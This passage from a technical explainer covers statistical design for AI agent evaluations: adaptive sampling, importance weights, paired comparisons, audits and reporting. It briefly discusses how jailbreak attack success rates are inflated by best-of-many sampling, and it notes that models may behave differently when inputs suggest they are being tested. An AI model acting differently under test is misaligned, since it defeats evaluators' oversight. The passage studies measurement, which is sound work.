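where the evaluator must justify the allowance $b$ from outside the test. On the mix chosen for A, switching from A to B has $\mu = 0.029$ and $G = -0.044$, so $b$ would have to be at least 7.3 points. No number of runs on that mix would reveal this. If the evaluator weights the groups correctly, $\mu$ equals $G$ and no allowance is necessary.

### Reusing one agent's sampler

If an evaluator reuses a good allocation for A to test B, B's weighted score stays unbiased but becomes less precise. B's variance per run is about 0.210 with A's allocation, compared with 0.169 for proportional strata and 0.165 for B's own Neyman allocation. Plain sampling is worse than all three, at 0.239. B would need about 249 runs with A's allocation to match the precision of 200 runs with proportional strata.

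The loss comes from the easy group. Agent A almost never fails there, so its sampler assigns the group few runs, but B fails one easy run in five, and easy environments make up half the target. A sampler designed for one agent is least efficient for another when the second agent's results are unpredictable in environments that the first handled reliably.

A compromise allocation halfway between A's and the proportional one has about 77 easy, 87 medium and 36 hard runs. It raises A's variance by only 8% and brings B's to within 3% of the proportional figure. *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions* (Schnabel, Frazier and colleagues, 2016) describes the same trade-off for search engines. Adding a small constant to every sampling probability makes the collected data more useful for evaluating a future system, but less efficient for evaluating the current one.

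Evaluation data is easier to reuse for search engines than for agents. The expensive part of evaluating a search engine is asking people whether a document is relevant to a query, and that judgment can count towards the score of any system that returns the document. An agent's run doesn't directly measure another agent's performance, so the evaluator can reuse only the list of environments and the probabilities with which the sampler chose them.

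If B runs in freshly drawn environments, reusing A's allocation does at least spare B's group averages the bias that adaptive allocation causes.

### Both agents in the same environments

To compare two agents, the evaluator only needs the difference between their scores. Suppose both agents run once in each of $n$ environments drawn from the target distribution, and let $D = R_A - R_B$ be the difference between their results in one environment. The average of $D$ is an unbiased estimate of the true difference, and the variance of a single difference is

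$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \mathrm{Var}(R_A) + \mathrm{Var}(R_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R_A, R_B)$$

If the agents run in separately drawn environments, the covariance is zero. If they share environments, a sample with too many easy ones raises both scores, and much of that error cancels out in the difference. Provided that the two runs are otherwise independent, the covariance equals the covariance between the agents' success rates across environments, which for A and B is

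$$0.5(0.98)(0.80) + 0.3(0.50)(0.62) + 0.2(0.05)(0.10) - (0.65)(0.606) = 0.092$$

The variance of the difference therefore falls from 0.466 to 0.282, a reduction of about 40%, with no extra runs.

This technique is called common random numbers. Legg and Veness used it in AIQ by testing two agents on the same set of programs, and considered it particularly important for deciding whether to accept a new version of an agent. New versions tend to succeed and fail in the same places as old ones, so the covariance between their scores is large.

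The two runs can share more than the starting state. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a paired rollout as two runs that share the task, the responses from outside services and any other randomness in the environment, while each language model samples its tokens independently. Sharing must not change the conditions that either agent would face if tested alone. For example, giving both agents a recorded set of customer replies would break this rule if the second agent asked the customer different questions.

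It also helps to test both agents in the same batch. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) retested four trained agents on the same 19 tasks with the same configuration, and one score changed by +0.061, −0.042, +0.112 and +0.159 across the four agents. The paper therefore compares agents only within a batch, where disturbances from the environment and the user simulator affect both agents.

Miller calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance, because evaluators often run models on the same questions anyway. Wang measured its effect on many evaluations and found that the variance of the paired difference between two models with similar scores is usually close to $p(1-p)$, the variance of one model's result. Independent samples would give about twice that, so pairing typically reduces variance as much as doubling the number of questions would.

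Most of the remaining noise usually comes from the runs. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the choice of questions typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error as random variation in the answers did. Repeated runs can therefore be more useful for comparing agents than for estimating one agent's average, especially if the evaluator has already used every available task. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for a significant result without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points if the evaluator also averages over many answers.

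### Pairing or separate samplers

Comparing two agents with common random numbers requires running both in the same environments. Separate adaptive samplers conflict with this because each favors the environments where its own agent's results vary most, and these may differ between the agents.

In the original example, every environment in a group gives an agent the same chance of success, so pairing can't remove any noise within a group. Real environments differ. Suppose A and B keep their average success rates in each group, but now tend to fail in the same environments, so that only one of them succeeds in 19.6% of easy, 31% of medium and 9.5% of hard environments. (If their results within each group were independent, these figures would be 21.2%, 50% and 14%.)

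For success-or-failure results, $D$ is 1, 0 or −1, and its square is 1 whenever the agents disagree. The variance of the paired difference in group $k$ is therefore

$$\tau_k^2 = d_k - \delta_k^2$$

where $d_k$ is the disagreement rate and $\delta_k$ is the difference between the two success rates. The argument behind Neyman allocation then applies unchanged, with $\tau_k$ in place of $\sigma_k$, so the best number of pairs is

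$$n_k \propto w_k\tau_k$$

The value of $\tau_k$ is 0.404 for the easy group, 0.544 for the medium group and 0.304 for the hard group, so the 200 pairs are divided into 95 easy, 76 medium and 29 hard. This is close to B's own allocation because B's failures cause most of the disagreements on easy environments.

The next table compares several ways to spend 200 runs on each agent. All of them estimate the same 4.4-point difference.

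| Environments | Allocation | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Plain random sampling | 4.83 points |
| Separate | Each agent's own Neyman allocation | 3.42 |
| Shared | A's Neyman allocation | 3.34 |
| Shared | Plain random sampling | 3.23 |
| Shared | Proportional strata | 3.07 |
| Shared as far as possible | Each agent's own Neyman allocation | 3.04 |
| Shared | Neyman allocation for the difference | 3.01 |

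Running both agents on the same randomly sampled environments gives a more precise comparison here than optimising a separate sampler for each agent. An evaluator can therefore make each agent's score estimate more precise and still get a less precise estimate of the difference between them.

The method in the second-to-last row of the table avoids most of the conflict. The evaluator shuffles the environments in each group once, and every agent attempts them in that order until it has used its allocation. The 53 easy environments that A attempts are then the first 53 of B's 99. This works when the sampler sets how many environments each agent gets from each group, but not when it picks individual tasks based on each agent's predicted failures.

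If the agents' results within each group are independent, as in the original example, separate allocations are slightly better, with a standard error of 3.42 points compared with 3.50 for the best shared allocation.

Even with the best design here, 200 pairs are too few to reliably detect the 4.4-point difference. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level would require about 740 pairs, compared with 1,890 runs per agent under plain sampling with separate environments.

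The standard formulas in evaluation software may not apply to these designs. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a collection of tests that calculates the paired standard error as the standard deviation of the differences divided by $\sqrt N$. This formula is correct when tasks are drawn at random from the target. With any other allocation, the evaluator has to calculate the difference and its variance within each group, then combine them using the target shares.

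### Looking for disagreements

The same idea works for samplers that choose environments individually. Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, derived the sampling distribution that gives a comparison of two models the greatest statistical power. With $\Delta$ as the true difference, it is

$$q(e) \propto p(e)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(D-\Delta)^2 \mid e\big]}$$

The sampler therefore favours environments where the two models are likely to get different results. Importance weights correct for this preference.

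In experiments with two models, including a comparison of spam filters, this approach needed 70% to 90% fewer labels than random sampling to identify the better model equally often, without increasing the rate of false positives.

Savings on that scale are unlikely for agents. Sawade and colleagues could see both models' predictions before requesting a label. When two classifiers give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so labeling that example can't show which is more accurate. With agents, an evaluator has to run both to find out whether they disagree.

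With more than two agents, the evaluator needs a single allocation that serves all the comparisons. Schnabel and colleagues compare each system with the average of all the systems and favour items on which the systems differ most from that average. This usually required at most half as many judgments as earlier sampling methods. The method does not sample items that affect every system's score equally, however much they matter to the absolute scores.

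### Adapting the agents instead of the environments

A ranking method can also adapt which agents it tests without changing the mix of environments. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) ranks robot control policies by choosing which policy to run next, but always draws the environment from the target distribution. Each policy's raw average therefore still estimates its performance on the target mix, and the method stops running policies that are clearly best or worst.

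The statistical difficulty is the number of comparisons. Eight policies make 28 pairs, and a simple correction that divides a 5% risk of error equally would leave less than 0.2% for each pair. *AnyRank* starts by giving more of the allowed risk to pairs that seem easy to separate, for example because they differed clearly in simulation. Once the test has decided a pair, its share goes to the undecided pairs. The evaluator can check the results at any time and stop with a partial ranking, and the probability of any wrong decision stays below the chosen limit.

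A poor simulation makes the procedure slower but doesn't invalidate it, as long as the evaluator fixes the initial budget before collecting data. In simulated and real robot tests, the procedure needed up to 50% fewer hardware trials than other methods with similar guarantees. The published algorithm draws a new environment for each run, so it doesn't use common random numbers. Its guarantee covers the ranking, but the policies' average scores can still be slightly biased because each policy's results affected how often it ran.

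### Choosing tasks and agents together

*Active Evaluation of General Agents*, published in January 2026, has an algorithm pick one task and two agents in each round. The algorithm receives a noisy score for each agent and updates its ranking of all the agents. The researchers compare that ranking with the true one after every round and average the error over 10,000 rounds, so methods that find a good ranking sooner score better.

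For an evaluator interested in the top $k$ of $m$ agents, the error combines the share of the true top $k$ that the ranking misses with the share of pairs among them that it puts in the wrong order. The first share has a weight of $(m-k)/(m-1)$, which is 5/7 for eight agents and $k=3$. If $k=8$, this weight is zero and only the order counts.

The synthetic tests had eight agents and 50 tasks. The researchers started from a true ranking and gave each task its own ranking, which differed from the true one by a random amount. A dispersion setting controlled how much the rankings varied between tasks, from 0 (every task has the true ranking) to 1 (all rankings are equally likely). For the test on real data, they simulated noisy scores from the published means and standard deviations of eight agents on 57 Atari games.

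The table shows the average error of five methods. Elo is the chess rating system, which uses only wins, draws and losses. Soft Condorcet optimisation looks for ratings that contradict as few of the pairwise results as possible.

| Method | Choice of tasks | Dispersion 0.3, top 3 | Dispersion 0.3, all 8 | Dispersion 0.6, top 3 | Atari, top 3 | Atari, all 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform averaging | Random | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.049 | 0.242 | 0.260 |
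| Elo | Random | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| Soft Condorcet optimisation | Random | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.063 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Proportional representation | Representative subset | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| Nash averaging | Favours tasks where agents do badly | 0.124 | 0.088 | 0.285 | 0.241 | 0.106 |

Nash averaging was by far the worst method on the synthetic data, with about 40 times the error of uniform averaging in two of the three settings. It ranks agents on a different target, so its error doesn't simply reflect inefficient sampling.

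### Nash averaging and the hardest mix

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) introduced Nash averaging because duplicated tasks can distort an ordinary average. If a benchmark contains 20 near-copies of one easy task, an agent that is good at that task gains an undeserved lead. Nash averaging treats evaluation as a game in which one player chooses a mix of agents to maximise the score and the other chooses a mix of tasks to minimise it. At equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own mix. Each agent's rating is its average score on the equilibrium mix of tasks, and adding copies of a task doesn't change the ratings.

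For agents A and B, the task player would choose only hard environments, since both agents do worst there. B's rating would be 0.10 and A's 0.05, so B would rank first based on a group that makes up a fifth of the target. If the evaluator first rescaled each group's scores to run from 0 to 1, as Balduzzi and colleagues did for Atari, the two agents would tie. Neither method uses the target shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

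Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control of the distribution away from the user and may weight tasks in ways the user has good reason to reject. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that a method unaffected by copies cannot represent a task's importance and may assess agents on just a few tasks even when plenty of data exist.

Performance on the hardest mix can still be worth knowing. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) compared Atari agents using a method based on grades instead of raw scores, and found that an agent called Rainbow was the strongest even when an adversary chose the games. That result is useful for judging robustness, but an average over a stated distribution requires a different calculation. The version of Nash averaging in the 2026 study occasionally chose tasks at random, so every task could be selected. An evaluator could therefore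 have used its runs to estimate the ordinary average by weighting the tasks equally instead of by the equilibrium mix.

### Why uniform sampling isn't the general winner

Uniform averaging did very well on the synthetic data when the tasks mostly gave similar rankings of the agents, but this is weak evidence about uniform sampling. Elo and soft Condorcet optimisation also chose tasks at random and sampled agents in the same way, so the differences between the three methods come from how they turned scores into a ranking.

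The synthetic scores also left little room for adaptive sampling to help, because every agent's score on every task had the same standard deviation, 20 points on a scale where the means ranged from 0 to 100. Neyman allocation samples noisier tasks more heavily, and here no task was noisier than any other.

Proportional representation, which picks a subset of tasks to reflect the range of rankings in the full set, did best when the tasks disagreed strongly. This is not clear evidence for adaptive task selection, because the best setting kept all 50 tasks and so in practice sampled them uniformly. The researchers suggest that the method's advantage may have come from estimating a ranking for each task and then combining those rankings by vote. On Atari, the error for the top three rose from 0.045 with all 57 games to 0.123 when the method dropped more than half of them.

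The Atari results also depend on which ranking is treated as true. No independent one exists for those agents, so the researchers used the consensus ranking that disagreed least, on average, with the rankings from the 57 games. A consensus ranking counts only which agent beats which in each game, while uniform averaging also counts the size of each win, so an agent with a few enormous leads can rank higher on average score than in the consensus. Much of uniform averaging's error of 0.260 therefore probably arises because the two methods measure different things, and more runs wouldn't remove that part.

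Only Nash averaging and proportional representation adapted the choice of tasks. The researchers call for work on samplers that use uncertainty or correlations between tasks. A fair test of uniform sampling would change only the sampler, not the target or the ranking rule, and would include tasks with unequal noise.

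## Checking and reporting an adaptively sampled score

A reader can't tell from an adaptively sampled score which environments the agent ran in, or whether the evaluator corrected for how they were chosen. The evaluator has to record this information while the test is running. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to reanalyse published safety tests that had calculated success rates in incompatible ways. The logged data weren't detailed enough, so they had to run new experiments.

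### The order of work

An evaluator can use the following steps to design a test, and a reader can use them to check one.

1. Fix the target distribution and the exclusions before the first run. Late exclusions can change the score a great deal. If an evaluator dropped half of the hard environments because they kept timing out, agent A's true average would rise from 65% to 72%.
2. Log each run's environment, group and result, along with the probability with which the sampler chose it at that moment. The log should include crashes and reruns.
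3. Freeze the stopping rule. A fixed number of runs is simplest. An evaluator who checks for a significant difference between two equally good agents at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first one, has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%.
4. Compare the environments run with the target distribution, one feature at a time.
5. Inspect the weights.
6. Run the agent on a separate audit sample drawn from the target distribution.

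The first three steps agree with general official guidance. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, advised evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and what they exclude, to keep full logs, and to report standard errors or intervals. The network also considers it best practice to preregister, which means agreeing on the experiments, and even on a draft of the report, before starting work with the model. Evaluators who use an adaptive sampler can preregister the rule that will choose the environments, since they can't list the environments in advance.

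The guidance doesn't settle whether adaptive sampling is acceptable. It excludes agent tests, although it says many of its practices apply to them, and it calls the status of cheaper evaluations that use less compute an open question. NIST, the US standards agency, does cover agents in a draft described in its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It published the draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March.

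### Comparing the sample with the target

For agent A's 200 optimally allocated runs, the comparison by difficulty looks like this.

| Group | Target share | Share of runs | Weight of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 26.5% | 1.89 |
| Medium | 30% | 57% | 0.53 |
| Hard | 20% | 16.5% | 1.21 |

The evaluator intended this shift, and the weights reverse it exactly. Comparing features that the sampler didn't use, such as the website, programming language or task length, reveals more. The weighted share of each feature should match the target, apart from chance differences. The published AIQ comparison of program lengths was a check of this kind, though without the weights.

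A single number for the overlap between the two distributions is a poor substitute. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a paper on evaluating language-model systems, includes one such measure, which divides the data into bins and adds up the square roots of the products of the two shares:

$$A = \sum_b \sqrt{p_b\,q_b}$$

This equals 1 if the distributions match in every bin and 0 if they don't overlap. With difficulty groups as the bins, agent A's test scores 0.96. But a sampler that skipped the hard group and divided its runs between the other two in proportion to their shares would still score 0.89. Agent A's expected success rate in those runs would be 80%. A table with one row per group would show that the hard group had no runs.

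The average importance weight can also reveal a large omission. It should be close to 1, but here it would be 0.8 because a fifth of the target is missing. It can't reveal that rare cases are missing, as the customer-service example showed.

### Effective sample size

Evaluators often summarise the weights with the effective sample size:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}$$

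If all the weights are equal, this is the number of runs. If one run has nearly all the weight, it is close to 1. Agent A's weights add up to 200, and their squares add up to

$$53(1.887)^2 + 114(0.526)^2 + 33(1.212)^2 \approx 269$$

so the effective sample size is 40,000/269, or about 149.

Adaptive sampling reduced the standard error from 3.4 points with plain sampling to 1.9. Plain sampling would need about 650 runs to reach the same standard error.

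The two figures differ because the effective sample size takes no account of the results. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the formula to an approximation that replaces the true variance of the weighted estimate with

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\mathrm{Var}(W)\right)$$

where $\sigma^2/n$ is the variance under plain sampling. This makes unequal weights look harmful in every case. For agent A, it would give a standard error of 3.9 points. But the sampler gave large weights to easy runs, whose results hardly vary, and small weights to medium runs, whose results vary most. That is why the real error is so much smaller.

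Elvira and colleagues point out that the effective sample size formula can never give more than the number of runs, so it can't show an improvement over plain sampling. It also can't give less than 1, even when the true variance is infinite, and it doesn't measure how varied the samples are. In the test that skipped the hard group, all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is 200, the maximum.

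The figure of 149 is still useful for quantities that are nearly unrelated to the weights. Suppose 40% of the environments in each of agent A's groups require a web browser. The weighted share in the sample should be 40%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6/149}$, or 4 percentage points. A weighted share of 25% would be almost four standard errors too low, which suggests a fault in the sampler or its log.

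A low effective sample size is also a reason to check individual weights. *Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends reporting the largest weight as a share of the total. For agent A, that share is just under 1%. If it were 20%, a single run could determine the result, and the usual error bar would be unreliable.

*Beyond Effective Sample Size* (Mousavi and Elvira, 2026) proposes counting the effective number of different sampling distributions when a sampler combines several surrogates. If four surrogates all favour payment time-outs, the weights may look well balanced even though the evaluator effectively has only one surrogate. The measure detects this duplication, but it can't detect a kind of failure that none of the surrogates has learned to recognise.

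### What an audit can detect

An audit tests the target shares, the weights and the software together. The evaluator draws new environments directly from the target distribution, runs the agent once in each, and compares the plain average of these new scores with the weighted score.

With 100 audit runs, agent A's plain average has a standard error of 4.8 points and the weighted score has one of 1.9. The difference between them therefore has a standard error of 5.1 points. Only a gap of more than about 10 points would be statistically significant, and the true gap would have to be about 14 points for the audit to detect it 80% of the time. Forgetting to apply the weights would lower agent A's expected score by almost 10 points, and an audit of this size would detect that mistake less than half the time.

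To reduce the margin to 5 points, the audit would need about 750 runs. Its plain average would then be more precise than the adaptive score it was supposed to check.

Rare failures are even harder to audit. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs would be absent from 90% of 100-run audits, so an audit that finds no failures is almost no evidence that a failure search has found every important one.

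Stratifying the audit in proportion to the target would reduce the margin from 10 points to 7. But that audit would rely on the same target shares as the original score, so it couldn't reveal an error in them. Checking the shares separately often takes less work. If the evaluator can classify environments without running the agent, they can use 10,000 random draws to estimate the easy group's share with a standard error of half a point.

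An evaluator who uses the same sampler for every release can also combine the audits. Ten audits of 100 runs each, each compared with the weighted score for the same release, would estimate the average gap with a standard error of 1.6 points. This helps if the fault persists across releases, as a wrong share would, but not if it affected only one release.

The evaluator should decide in advance whether the audit runs will also count towards the score. Including those runs only when they agree with the score would make the result look more certain than it is.

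### Precise averages and thinly sampled groups

The standard error of 1.9 points applies only to agent A's overall average. The hard group had 33 runs, and the agent would succeed in one or two of them. With two successes, the estimated success rate is 6%, and an exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 20%. An evaluator could report that agent A rarely solves hard environments, but not whether it solves one in ten or one in a hundred.

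This uncertainty has little effect on the overall score, because the weighted average multiplies the hard group's error by 0.2. The gap between a group's own error and its effect on the overall score is larger for smaller groups. Suppose environments involving medical records made up 1% of the target, and the agent succeeded in half of them. Neyman allocation would give that group about four of the 200 runs. Its success rate would have a standard error of 25 points, but this would contribute only a quarter of a point of error to the overall average, before being combined with the other groups' errors.

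If a group's result matters, the evaluator has to set the number of runs for that group separately. A standard error of 5 points requires 100 runs in a group with a 50% success rate. The report should give the number of runs beside every group result, since readers will otherwise assume the groups are as precise as the total. As the pilot example showed, adaptive allocation can also bias a group's success rate noticeably while hardly affecting the average.

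### Wording the result

The table uses agent A's expected results for the first two designs and invented results for the others.

| Design | Claim it supports | Sentence for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | An estimate of the average over the stated target | "Agent A's estimated success rate is 65% (95% interval 61% to 69%) on a mix of 50% easy, 30% medium and 20% hard environments. We allocated 200 runs adaptively and weighted the results by target share." |
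| Raw score | A description of the runs made | "Agent A succeeded in 111 of 200 runs, 57% of which were in medium environments. This is not an estimate for the target mix." |
| Filtered tasks | A ranking on the selected tasks | "Agent A ranked third of 12 agents on the 40 tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved." |
| Failure search | Proof that certain failures can happen | "We searched 500 high-risk situations and found 12 failures. This does not show how often agent A fails in ordinary use." |

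If a failure search covers the whole target and the evaluator has logged the selection probabilities, importance weights can turn its results into an estimate of the first kind. Getting such an estimate from a filtered benchmark requires a model of the omitted tasks.

The report also has to state whether the interval describes the listed tasks or the wider population they came from. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes the two and notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the listed questions but not across the wider population. NIST argues that evaluators should adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. For a weighted score, these include the target shares, the sampling rule and the formula for the standard error.

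Researchers who try to make a model misbehave usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack worked. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two such rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and the tests measure those quantities accurately. They also require a stated distribution of requests and a stated definition of success for each quantity.

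In one published comparison, a new attack method had a success rate of 89% and an older one had 31%. The new method generated 392 responses to each request and selected the most promising one, while the older one generated a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. Weighting the requests correctly wouldn't remove this difference. The same problem arises if one agent gets a single run per environment and another gets repeated runs until it fails.

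The choice of requests can be just as misleading. Another study reported attack success rates above 80% on two models in the category of political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and judged that compliance would clearly violate the provider's policy for only one of them. A model could therefore score badly by answering harmless questions, and scores from two sets of requests might differ for this reason alone.

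Grading errors can also reverse a comparison. In one of their examples, two systems both misbehave in 50% of cases, and an automated judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two, the systems' expected scores are 60% and 46%. An adaptive sampler would estimate those wrong scores more precisely.

### A precise score for the wrong population

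Correct weights recover the target distribution that the evaluator chose, even if it doesn't resemble the work the agent will do after release. If agent A's real users brought it 30% easy, 30% medium and 40% hard environments, its success rate in use would be 46%, although 65% is correct for the stated mix.

A user who knows the real mix can correct this if the report includes the success rate and number of runs for each group. With the same 200 runs, the new estimate of 46% would have a standard error of 2.1 points. But the correction assumes that the hard environments in the test are like the hard ones in use. The International Network also warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests they are being tested, and reweighting the groups cannot correct for that.

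The scaffold is another part of the test conditions that task sampling leaves unchanged. In their October 2026 study, Hardy and colleagues analysed more than 30,000 runs from 22 agent benchmarks to find out which conclusions the leaderboards could support. For a ranking of the underlying models, their measure of reliability is

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{n_S} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_T n_S}}$$

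Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the lasting variation between models, $\sigma_{MT}^2$ measures how much their relative performance changes from task to task, $\sigma_{MS}^2$ measures how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining noise. The test uses $n_T$ tasks and $n_S$ scaffolds.

Adding tasks reduces the two terms that contain $n_T$, but not the scaffold term. If $\sigma_{MS}^2$ were as large as $\sigma_M^2$, a test with two scaffolds could not have a reliability above 0.67, however many tasks it included. With four scaffolds, the limit would be 0.80. These limits also apply to an adaptive sampler that chooses only tasks.

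Adding unlimited similar tasks to Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, would raise the estimated reliability of its model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree on the order of the models, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. They are very uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

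If the claim is about models across many kinds of agent work, the savings from adaptive sampling may be better spent on other benchmarks and scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks per benchmark would reach 0.71 for roughly $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. These projections are for rankings, and the scores themselves were substantially less reliable. Even a ranking that holds for similar tasks may not hold in real use.

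### When not to adapt

Adaptive allocation helps little when outcomes are similarly unpredictable in every group. Suppose an agent's success rates on easy, medium and hard environments were 80%, 50% and 20%, and the target shares were the same as agent A's. Stratifying in proportion to those shares would reduce the variance by 23% compared with plain sampling. The optimal allocation would reduce the remaining variance by only about 1%, which hardly justifies running a pilot and weighting the results.

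Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can do worse than an equal split. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, studied experiments that compare a treated group with an untreated one. With normally distributed results and ten pilot observations per group, Neyman allocation did worse unless one group's standard deviation was at least 1.43 times the other's. With 25 per group, the threshold was 1.23. When both groups' success rates are between 20% and 80%, the ratio of their standard deviations can't exceed 1.25.

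These thresholds don't apply exactly to success-or-failure results, because the quality of the variance estimates also depends on kurtosis, a measure of how much rare, extreme results contribute to the variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution, 1 for an agent that succeeds half the time, and 18 for one that succeeds 5% of the time. A short pilot is therefore more reliable than Cai and Rafi's example suggests for success rates near 50%, and less reliable for rates near 0% or 100%.

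On a fixed benchmark, a random subset may be accurate enough. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of shortening 70 benchmarks, ten of them for agents. On the agent benchmarks, random subsets containing 20% of the tasks had an average error of 3.65 percentage points, compared with 3.80, 3.90 and 7.19 points for three established kinds of selection method.

Random subsets occasionally produce large errors. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so an unlucky subset makes nearly all their scores too high or nearly all too low, and testing more models doesn't average this out. Rankings are affected less because much of the error is common to all the models. Ling and colleagues reduce the risk by drawing many random subsets and keeping the one on which a few already tested models score closest to their averages over a larger pool. This lowered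 the error from 3.65 to 3.14 points. Evaluators who already have results from earlier agents can do the same without extra runs.

Plain or proportional sampling is also more practical when one set of environments must serve several purposes, such as estimating agent A's average, testing agent B and measuring success on hard environments. The evaluator can reuse a fixed proportional sample for later versions of the agents, but needs to replace it occasionally as they improve.

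Sometimes the evaluator doesn't know the target shares. A company may have a log of customer requests but no reliable way to sort them by difficulty or estimate how common each kind is. A random sample of that log represents the recorded requests without weights. An adaptive sampler could draw from the same log, but only if it recorded a valid selection probability for each request. If the company can't guarantee that, it should sample at random and accept the wider error bar.
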